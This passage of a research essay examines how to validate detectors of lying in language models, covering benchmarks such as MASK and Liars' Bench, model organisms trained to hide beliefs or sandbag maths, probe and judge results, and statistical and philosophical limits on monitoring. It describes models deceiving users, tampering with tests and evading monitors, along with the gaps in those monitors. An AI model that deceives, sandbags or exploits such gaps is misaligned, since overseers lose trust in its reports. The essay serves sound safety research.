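Chatbots rarely deceive people by default, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a fictional scene, describing the agent's posture and steady voice, in which the agent assured the President that the documents were safe. This reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but writing a lie for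 a character is different from trying to deceive the user.

Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had. Gemini often answered "AI safety researcher" for prompts from several parts of MASK, but rarely for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenario was, so these answers don't show that Gemini regarded the scenario as fiction when replying to the prompt itself.

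In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, adds that a correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and requests only a single letter. If a model answers incorrectly here but correctly without the threat, the benchmark labels the reply a lie. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems unlikely that a model intent on deceiving the user would add this. Gemma may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the request for one letter, though it may also have tried to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation.

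Inferring a belief from an action usually requires knowing what the agent wants. A model that gives a wrong letter may know the answer and want to stop the user, or it may want to help but be mistaken. Researchers can assume that animals have familiar goals such as finding food, but they know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Asking the question without the threat shows what the model believes in that setting, but the threat or the instructions could change its belief.

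A system prompt does seem able to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit its real identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once it was told it could stop role-playing.

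If prompts can change a model's beliefs, a contradiction between its answers in two contexts doesn't prove that it lied in either. This may partly explain the unstable labels that Hopkins and colleagues found. Researchers can question the model further in the same context, but its answers will be unreliable if it is keeping up a lie.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better labels or do without them. They think all five are useful but none removes the underlying difficulty.

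Researchers could try to detect known falsehoods instead of the intention to deceive. Known falsehoods are easier to elicit, and researchers don't have to show that they served a strategy. But a falsehood is known only if the model believes the opposite, so the label still depends on what the model believes. A model can also produce a false sentence by reflex, and it is unclear whether false statements made while playing a role should count as known falsehoods.

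Researchers could instead take labels from the chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But if researchers treat all other replies as honest, they mislabel every deception the model didn't write about. A probe that only recognised written statements about deceiving would then appear to detect deception very well. Today's models generally need written reasoning to carry out complicated deception, but later ones may manage without it or write it in a form people can't read.

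Developers might also be able to give a model a known belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. They know which belief they tried to instil, but they still have to check whether the model acquired it, because models don't always do so, particularly when the claim is implausible. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check by asking it, so they would need to choose a belief that shows in the model's other behaviour.

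Researchers can also study deception as it arises in practice, for example when a coding agent tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which gives better evidence of what it believes than conversation alone. But its behaviour also has more possible explanations. The agent may tamper only because training rewarded it, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings.

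Finally, detectors trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can test it without labelled examples of strategic deception. A company would want such a test before withdrawing a valuable model because a detector flagged it.

### Whether there is always a fact to know

Some of these questions may have no answer. Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, when several attributions of belief predict the same behaviour, there may be no deeper fact about which is correct. In their example, someone gets to the office and realises that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just on some flat surface.

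Knowledge requires truth. If it is indeterminate whether a model believed its own statement, then it isn't true that the model lied or that it was sincere, so nobody can know either, even with a detector. More evidence would not help, because there would be no fact for it to reveal.

But not all beliefs are indeterminate. The person without a keycard certainly doesn't believe they are holding one. If a model gives the same answer to a question in every wording, relies on that answer when it acts, and contradicts it only to a user it has a reason to mislead, then on any sensible interpretation it lied. Philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations could also argue that the model's activations determine what it believes in some cases where its behaviour doesn't.

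The most sensible response is to give unclear cases their own label. Forcing them into "lie" or "honest" makes the error rates depend on an arbitrary decision. It also penalizes a detector for scoring them near 0.5, which may be the best possible score.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues tried to separate lies from mistakes in Liars' Bench, a benchmark they released in 2025. They took a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as containing 72,863 lies and honest responses produced by four open-weight models. Its seven data sets vary what the lie is about and why the model tells it. The lies include those told on instruction, lies about insider trading and false denials of knowledge. Two of the data sets use models fine-tuned to lie.

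At the usual 1% threshold, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the data sets. A language model judge did best overall, but it couldn't detect lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Only a probe trained on the benchmark detected those lies.

In this data set, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave the reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times. The reply was a lie in the 78 cases where Llama had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and honest in the other 112. The judge could consider how hard each question was, but it failed because the reply was identical whether or not it was a lie.

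A detector could score well on this data set without detecting lies. The prompt asked only whether the model knew the answer. In 125 of its 139 lies, Llama denied knowing, while many honest responses said that it knew. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a detector that only recognised denials would have an AUROC of 0.916, so they also tested detectors on the identical replies alone.

For this comparison, they looked for a direction in activation space that reflects whether a model knows an answer. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Scores along this direction separated lies from identical honest denials on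 two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The wording of the reply can't explain the successes, but differences between the questions could, since a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time.

The labels in Liars' Bench are reliable only if a model keeps its beliefs under pressure. Cooney and colleagues also found noisy labels in the part of the benchmark that includes the question about biological weapons.

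### Verifying the belief first

Cooney and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of belief before testing detectors. Besides the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, they tested a rebuilt version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, their own "Did you lie?" probe, and a classifier that uses unrelated questions. For the classifier, they put 50 fixed yes-or-no questions to the monitored model after a reply and checked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

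The researchers began with prompted lies. They gave trivia questions to 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But some prompts involved role-play, which might change what a model believes, so the researchers consider these data better for comparing detectors than for showing that any of them detects lies.

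For trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. One kind treats every user as female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another does badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. To make each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected replies, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the corrected replies without the prompt.

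The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The models might have just learned to write such reasoning, so the researchers also set tasks that draw on the belief without mentioning it. For example, when someone asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased", the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 organisms behaved as if the user had the intended gender in 78% of such tasks, compared with 60% for the Qwen 3.5 organisms and 49% for a comparable organism from Liars' Bench. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the organisms trained to fail at maths reasoned about underperforming.

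The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored lies a model had been trained to tell higher than honest replies fairly often, but at its threshold it did hardly better than guessing. So part of its failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat.

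To find out whether training caused the drop, they gave the original gender prompts to models without the extra training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so training probably weakened it. The other two detectors did badly on these models too, which suggests they can't detect this kind of lie however it arises.

The judge, which reads the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected examples in which a reader could recognise the model's belief from its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that any test set of confirmed lies involves a similar circularity. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a way of detecting the lie. Test sets therefore include only lies that some method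 can detect in some setting, and a true positive rate measured on them may not apply to lies that no existing method can detect.

### A property defined by an experiment

Researchers don't have this problem when they can define a property by an experiment and then carry it out. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, did so for reliance on a hint. They gave a model a question together with a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020", and then ran it again without the remark. If a₁ is the answer with the hint and a₀ the answer without it, the label is

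Y = 1 if a₁ ≠ a₀ and a₁ matches the hint, and Y = 0 otherwise

The hints were always correct. With wrong hints, a monitor could recognise reliance from the answer alone, because a model would rarely reach a particular wrong answer by itself. The monitors received only the run with the hint, while the label depended on both runs. The model always chose its most probable next token, so one rerun was enough to determine the label. With random sampling, researchers would have to compare how often each answer occurred over many runs.

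The experiments used small models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and trained further to rely on hints. In maths problems, this reliance often showed in the written reasoning. The last step of the calculation contradicted the final answer in 79% of cases with reliance and 4% without. In common-sense questions, where a model can find plausible support for several answers, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of cases with reliance and 7% without. In most settings, the best monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer. Its AUROC on a new set of common-sense questions was 0.76 for models that reasoned in words. For one type of model that reasoned in internal vectors instead, the AUROC fell from 0.78 on familiar questions to 0.53 on new ones.

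Because the labels are reliable, the result of 0.53 clearly means that the monitor failed. A similar result for a lie detector could also mean that the labels were wrong.

Even here, the experiment establishes only whether the hint changed the answer, which can be less than the label's name suggests. Suppose a model copies the right answer from a hint but would have calculated it without help. Rerunning the model without the hint gives the same answer, so the label is 0, although the model did rely on the hint in the ordinary sense. Rerunning a model without its incentive to lie would have a similar limit, because a different answer could mean that its belief had changed.

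### Right about the wrong property

A detector's labels can also be accurate for a property other than the one its users care about. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, illustrates this with the American court case Bronston v. United States. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

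Berger first tested whether language models can mislead in this way. For each of 97 questions, a model chose among an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. When the question was what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When instructed to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading option 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than the roughly 32 expected from guessing.

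He then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, presented either as bare sentences or as replies to a question. He applied each probe to all three kinds of answer, in the format it was trained on. The table gives the share of answers each probe flagged.

| Model and format | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
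| Llama, replies | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, bare sentences | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, replies | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma, bare sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, replies | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With bare sentences, all three probes flagged false answers significantly more often than misleading ones. Using replies instead narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral, whose probes were the least accurate at telling true statements from false ones.

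Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. The Llama probe flags 54% of misleading bare sentences. None of them is false, so every flag is an error if the probe is meant to detect falsehood. If it is meant to detect deception, the flags are correct, but it misses the other 46%. The probe's input also left out the question, so nothing in it could show that a sentence was a misleading answer. Berger suggests that a deception detector should compare what the model represents as true with what the model represents its listener as believing. He acknowledges that his models chose from prepared answers on instruction, so they may have been role-playing or responding by reflex.

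He presents the results as an objection to Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting known falsehoods would be enough to catch all strategic deception. But their proposal included asking the model follow-up questions. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he personally had ever had an account, Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. Follow-up questions work only if someone thinks to ask the right one.

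Von Klinski and colleagues note that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when its training data effectively make it a lie detector. An auditor should therefore describe a flag by what the training labels recorded, not by the detector's name. Even a perfect detector of insincerity might not flag harmful conduct that a model sincerely endorses.

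## How a monitor's reliability should be established

Developers can run a monitor on labelled cases and count its mistakes. How well this count measures reliability depends on how they chose the cases, the labels and the threshold. Some of these choices bias the result if developers make them after seeing the scores.

### Stating the claim

The first step is to write down a testable claim that specifies the hidden property, the population of cases, the threshold and both error rates. For example, a developer might claim that, on a certain chatbot version's replies to bank customers, the monitor with a threshold of 0.7 flags at least 80% of the replies the chatbot believes to be false and at most 1 in 1,000 of the others. If the claim omits any of these details, the developer can later choose whatever makes the results look best.

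The threshold is easy to leave out because calculating an AUROC doesn't require one. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested it on the part of Liars' Bench where Llama falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, but at the threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught none of the 139 lies. Setting a separate threshold for each data set, to flag 1% of its honest answers, helped, but none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

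Separate claims also need separate results. Zhu and Chang (2026) argue in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* that a test can be perfectly reproducible and still support the wrong claim. They tested a fault detector on a simulated system and reported its coverage, false positives and other results separately, with no overall pass or fail. They reported 17 of the 72 combinations of component and operating condition as untested because these produced too little clean data for a comparison. Similarly, if a monitor's test set contains no tool calls, its developers should say that they didn't test it on tool calls, even if its overall error rates are excellent.

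### Labels and held-out cases

The second step is to get labels from evidence the monitor doesn't use. If a judge looks for lies in a model's written reasoning, and researchers label lies by reading the same reasoning, both may make the same mistakes, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

*Telling FIBS* sets out three ways to establish what a model believes. The conversation may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result the model has just received. The model may give one answer in a neutral setting and another under pressure. Or researchers may have trained the model on data that it could fit only by learning the relevant fact. None of these methods requires looking at activations, so all three can provide labels for testing a probe. The first is less suitable for testing a judge that reads the same conversation. All three can misidentify a model's belief when a prompt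 changes it.

The third step is to test the monitor on whole kinds of case held out of its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* splits its statements into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%), with no statement in both, so that a probe can't do well by recognising particular statements. But the lies in both sets follow the same sort of instruction, so a probe that recognises the instruction would pass. The paper therefore also scores each probe on kinds of lie missing from its training data.

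Probes can do much worse on data sets they weren't trained on. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' ordinary probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the data set they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. They did worse than chance in 6 of the 30 combinations of training set and test set.

Developers also need a final test set that they use only once, after choosing a detector. Suppose they instead try 100 useless detectors on the same 200 lies and 200 honest replies, and report only the best result. Chance alone gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of the 100 will probably score around 0.57, which looks slightly better than guessing.

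### Changing one thing at a time

The fourth step is to change the property while keeping the surface fixed, and then do the reverse. A good monitor's verdict should change only in the first comparison. Von Klinski and colleagues made the first kind of comparison by putting true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and Kumar made the second by asking models to answer like pirates and poets.

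*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots that check chemistry results. A chatbot receives a laboratory report that a chemist has verified and, in separate conversations, copies that each contain one error. In a small pilot, the chatbot found three of five errors when given a neutral request for an evaluation. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct report. Without that report, the test could not have distinguished a chatbot that detects errors from one that doubts everything. Changing exactly one thing is hard, and several of the pilot's altered reports differed from the original in more than the intended error.

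Conversations with identical replies can still differ in ways a monitor can detect. The research group EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Claiming not to know was a lie only for the first 60. Three language model judges separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

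The judges probably used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. Whether one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When questions were grouped by whether the judge could answer them, the remaining separation within each group was indistinguishable from chance. A judge's knowledge is evidence of what a similar model knows, but it could mislead when the monitored model has private knowledge or when its developers have removed a fact that most models have learned.

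Even an AUROC well above 0.5 may arise by chance. Al Zami's group tested 1,000 random directions in activation space on 190 identical denials from Llama, and about one in forty had an AUROC above 0.733. Three directions built from honest and deceptive role-play fell below that level, at 0.712 to 0.721, so their scores are no evidence that they detect lies. A direction built from answerable and unanswerable questions did better, at 0.793.

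As another control for models fine-tuned to lie, the same researchers scored the original model's activations on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If these scores also separate the lies from the other statements, the text must be enough to separate them, because the original model never acquired the belief that made those statements lies.

### Checks during use

The last step is to keep testing the monitor after deployment. Developers can add known lies and known honest replies to the traffic it checks. They can then notice a fall in its true positive rate even if nobody learns which ordinary replies are lies.

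Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of a certain kind of lie, and its developers plant 20 of them each week and investigate if it catches 14 or fewer. If the monitor still catches 90% on average, this will happen in about 1% of weeks. If its average has fallen to 70%, this will happen in about 58% of weeks, and the chance of it happening at least once in two weeks is 83%. The planted lies show only whether the monitor still catches lies of that kind, and they are less useful if the monitored model can recognise them as tests.

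Developers can also watch for changes in ordinary traffic, but a change doesn't prove that the monitor has failed. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, a separate detector checked for departures from reference data collected at one level of demand. On streams without faults, it raised 15 alarms in 15 checks at low demand, none in 15 at the reference level and 14 in 15 at high demand. Demand really had changed in the low and high groups, so the combined alarm rate of 64% is not simply a false alarm rate. Zhu and Chang treat such an alarm as a reason to collect new reference data before trusting the fault detector again.

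A probe needs to be validated again for each new version of the monitored model, because it depends on that particular model's activations. Al Zami's group used the same method to rebuild their knowledge direction inside two models fine-tuned to conceal the user's gender. The direction separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.861 on Llama and 0.440 on Mistral. The differences between two versions of one model are smaller and might matter less, but developers can't know that without testing.

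### How many cases are enough

If a monitor has an error rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

If a monitor makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. This means that a monitor with a higher error rate would make no errors in 300 trials less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%.

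To show that a false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 honest replies with no false alarms. The number rises quickly if there are a few false alarms.

| False alarms observed | Honest replies needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A monitor that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. If its actual false positive rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of no false alarms in 30,000 replies is only 22%, and even at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%. Developers should therefore choose the number of replies, and how many false alarms they will accept, before testing.

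Wrong labels also limit how accurately developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate. *Telling FIBS* estimates that 0.74% of its labels are wrong, which is low for this kind of data. If 0.74% of 30,000 replies labeled honest were really lies, a perfect monitor would flag about 220 replies that the developers would count as false alarms. They could review every flagged reply and correct the wrong labels, but they would have to judge each reply without relying on the monitor's verdict.

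The true positive rate is usually harder to measure than the false positive rate, because researchers have few confirmed lies to test on. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 confirmed lies, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 82% to 95%.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty steps from one conversation share a topic, a system prompt and probably a cause of error, so they provide less evidence than thirty steps from different conversations. Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes, but they based their main bound on 20 separate components of the system. None produced a false positive, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate. The same reasoning applies to kinds of lie. If a monitor works on ten kinds picked at random from all those that matter, it could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, however many examples of each the researchers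 tested.

None of these bounds applies to a different population, because the calculation assumes that the trials are random draws from the cases the claim covers. Suppose a monitor never flags an honest reply in ordinary chat but flags 20% of honest replies about fraud. Testing it on 30,000 ordinary replies instead of 300 will give a tighter bound, since it will still produce no false positives. But at a bank where half of all honest replies concern fraud, its false positive rate will be 10%.

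If the developers have tested each kind of reply separately, they can calculate the rate for a new mixture by weighting each kind's rate by its share of the honest replies. For a kind they haven't tested, the only safe upper limit on the rate is 100%.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Researchers can sometimes estimate a detector's error rates without knowing the truth about any case. In 1980, Hui and Walter published a method for doing this with medical tests. It requires two tests and two populations with different rates of the disease.

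Testing two lie detectors, A and B, on two populations of replies involves six unknowns: the true and false positive rates of each detector, and the base rate of lies in each population. In each population, a reply can trigger both detectors, only A, only B or neither. Those four frequencies add up to 100%, so only three are independent. The two populations therefore give six independent frequencies, as many as there are unknowns. The table shows invented results for 1,000 replies from each population.

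| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 365 | 135 | 85 | 415 |
| Population 2 | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |

In population 1, A flags 50% of the replies and B flags 45%. If their verdicts were unrelated, 22.5% of the replies (0.50 × 0.45) would be flagged by both. The actual overlap is 36.5%, an excess of 14 percentage points. In population 2, where A flags 18% and B flags 17%, the excess is 5.04 percentage points.

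The method assumes that the detectors' errors are independent given the truth: among lies, A is no more likely to miss the ones B misses, and among honest replies, A is no more likely to flag the ones B flags. The excess then exists only because both detectors respond to lying. If t is a detector's true positive rate, f its false positive rate and b the base rate,

excess = b(1 − b)(t_A − f_A)(t_B − f_B)

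The detectors also flag more replies in population 1 because more of them are lies. A's rate differs by 0.32 between the populations and B's by 0.28:

0.32 = (b₁ − b₂)(t_A − f_A)
0.28 = (b₁ − b₂)(t_B − f_B)

The product of these differences is 0.0896. Dividing each excess by this product removes the detectors' error rates and leaves only the base rates:

b₁(1 − b₁) = 1.5625(b₁ − b₂)²
b₂(1 − b₂) = 0.5625(b₁ − b₂)²

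Subtracting the second equation from the first and cancelling b₁ − b₂ gives 1 − b₁ − b₂ = b₁ − b₂, so b₁ is 0.5. Then b₂ is either 0.1 or 0.9. If b₂ were 0.9, both detectors would flag honest replies more often than lies. If the researchers can rule that out, b₂ is 0.1. The flag rates then imply that A catches 90% of lies and B catches 80%, and that each flags 10% of honest replies.

The method also assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful for detectors that do worse on unfamiliar material. The independence assumption is the more serious problem, because detectors trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases.

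Suppose that a fifth of lies are of a kind that neither detector's training data included, and that both detectors score these lies exactly as they score honest replies. The frequencies will be the same as in populations with a fifth fewer lies. The method will therefore underestimate both base rates, and it will estimate true positive rates of 90% for A and 80% for B when the real rates are 74% and 66%. All six equations will still fit perfectly, so the results won't show the error. If both detectors instead treat honest replies to persona prompts as lies, the method will count those replies as lies and underestimate the false positive rates.

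Three detectors and two populations give 14 independent frequencies for eight unknowns, which leaves six for checking the assumptions. But if all three detectors respond to the new kind of lie as they do to honest statements, the frequencies again fit those assumptions perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that language models share gaps in their knowledge. In EleutherAI's trivia experiment, the judge and the monitored model tended to miss the same questions. A model missed about 23% of all questions, but about 96% of those the other model had missed. The experiment compared a judge with the model it judged, not with another judge, but the result makes it risky to assume that two judges with similar training err independently. A probe and a check of system logs would be a better pair, though they could still fail on the same replies.

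### The experimenters' regress

Two philosophical objections suggest that no procedure could establish a detector's reliability. The sociologist Harry Collins drew the first from a dispute in physics. In the late 1960s, Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They needed to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect before they could tell whether their detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find that out.

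Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experimental results alone couldn't settle who was right, and that the dispute ended partly because scientists came to regard some experimenters as more credible than others.

The circularity seems even worse for deception. If one probe flags a model's denial of a secret goal as deceptive and another doesn't, researchers would want to know which probe is more reliable. But the obvious way to find out is to check which one classifies this kind of case correctly, and that requires already knowing whether the model is lying.

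The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate a detector with a known signal. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. They also doubted him because he had made an error in a computer program and had reported matching signals from two laboratories whose recordings turned out to be more than four hours apart.

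Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial pulses are enough like the real signal. Weber argued that his analysis was better suited to waves of a different shape. Franklin accepted that calibration isn't conclusive, but pointed out that the critics had also tried Weber's kind of analysis on their own data and found no waves.

Franklin has the better argument about Weber, but his reply is weaker for lie detectors. Model organisms and planted lies correspond to the calibration pulses. However, physicists had a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a strategic lie does to activations. Calibration can still show that a probe misses a lie it was supposed to catch, but it gives less reason to expect that a probe that catches planted lies will also catch spontaneous ones.

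### Checking a gauge by its own readings

The second objection comes from an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but has never checked its reliability. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it is right on this occasion. She does this many times, never finds a mistake, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

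Each step seems acceptable to a reliabilist. Her beliefs about the tank and the reading both come from reliable processes, and the final step is ordinary induction. Yet she has clearly not discovered that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued that it is a problem for any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. But if they must always know this first, it is hard to see how they could ever begin to gain knowledge from a source.

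One reply is that Roxanne's investigation is defective because it can have only one result. If the gauge were stuck at "full", she would still find it right every time. A dipstick would be a real test because it could disagree with the gauge. This reply explains what is wrong with her reasoning without implying that nobody can learn from a source they haven't checked, but it doesn't explain how people can know that the dipstick is reliable.

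Even careful developers can treat a monitor's verdicts as evidence of their own correctness without noticing. They might drop a test case because the label disagrees with the monitor and "looks wrong", but never re-examine labels that agree with it. They might also label replies with a judge trained on the monitor's verdicts. Both practices remove some of the results that could have counted against the monitor.

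### How thermometers improved without a standard

Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to compare its volume with the temperature, which they couldn't measure without a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they made progress anyway.

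People had reason to trust the first instruments for measuring temperature because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in lukewarm water, the two hands feel different temperatures, while the instrument gives a single reading. People could then use the instrument to correct the sense that had first given them reason to trust it.

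Scientists needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to put numbers on a thermometer's scale. Using thermometers they had marked with boiling water, they found that water boils at slightly different temperatures depending on the vessel and the air pressure. They then chose better fixed points, such as the temperature of steam at a standard pressure.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must at least do if the type is accurate. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air. This gave scientists a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove them right. Chang calls the whole process epistemic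 iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect and use it to build a better one, which they then use to correct the first.

So nobody has to establish the dipstick's reliability completely before using it, as long as later results can correct it. For lie detectors, simple instructed lies about well-known facts could serve as rough fixed points. A probe that detects these lies might reveal that some of the labels are wrong. Researchers could then confirm the errors with another method and train a better probe.

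Researchers can also apply a version of Regnault's test by building the same type of probe from different materials and checking whether the results agree. Natarajan and colleagues found that the performance of instruction-pair probes depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, just as mercury thermometers' readings depended on their glass. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt their knowledge direction from new questions, and it was almost identical to the original. When they removed the wording it shared with the benchmark, the direction still separated identical denials on Llama and Mistral. But its average AUROC across Mistral's data sets fell from 0.799 to 0.614, so part of its earlier success depended on that wording.

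The comparison with thermometers has limits. Probes can agree because they rely on the same shortcut. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity that affects mercury, air and many other things in regular ways, whereas "deception" may cover several states. If so, better measurement might lead researchers to replace the word with several others.

### Aletheia's Quest

A competition in the summer of 2026 followed these steps more closely than most research on lie detectors. Under the plan in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams would create data sets of lies and honest replies, and other teams would build detectors without seeing the test data. The organisers used the Liars' Bench definition of lying and ranked detectors by their average AUROC across all the held-out data sets.

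The strongest part of the competition's design was that it held out whole kinds of lie. Cadenza Labs' call for proposals, *Red Team*, asked the data set teams for new and difficult kinds of lie, and required them to keep the data private until the competition was over and to explain how they would verify their labels.

EleutherAI's experience as a competitor shows why the hidden data mattered. Its two researchers built about 290 detector modules and could submit to a public leaderboard every 30 minutes. The leaderboard used two validation sets, and a simple judge supplied by the organisers had an average AUROC of 0.961 on one and 0.556 on the other, so success on the first was weak evidence of success on the second. EleutherAI's final detectors averaged 0.926 using only the conversation and 0.945 with access to the model's internals. Another team reached about 0.97 on the last day.

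The held-out results were lower. Al Zami's group reports them for eight of the ten data sets, on which the top entry with access to internals averaged 0.868. The best scores on individual data sets ranged from 0.992, on models hiding a user's gender, to 0.610, on the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower, where random directions sometimes did as well.

An average AUROC does not measure error rates at a particular threshold, and the data sets were too small to establish a very low false positive rate. Al Zami and colleagues counted about 1,200 honest replies across the ten sets. A detector with no false alarms on these replies could still have a false positive rate of 0.25%.

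The ranking also doesn't show what a detector responded to. In EleutherAI's method, a judge first answered the question without seeing the monitored model's answer. The judge then rewrote the model's answer as a list of claims and assessed whether the answer was deceptive, partly by checking the claims against its own knowledge. This works well when models lie about facts that the judge knows, but it would presumably also flag many honest mistakes. EleutherAI doubts that fact-checking will work as well for more capable models, or for agents that mislead people by leaving things out.

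### The FIBS probes

*Telling FIBS*, published by researchers at FAR.AI in October 2026, tests probes trained on much more varied data than earlier probes were. The training data came from 28 families of transcripts, in which a falsehood usually contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. The four types of probe, trained on activations from six layers, ranged from simple linear probes to small neural networks that combine information across tokens and layers.

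They clearly define the property as a knowing falsehood. To apply the probes to agents, they add a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They then insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and use the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. If the agent has been working on a secret task, "No" is a falsehood.

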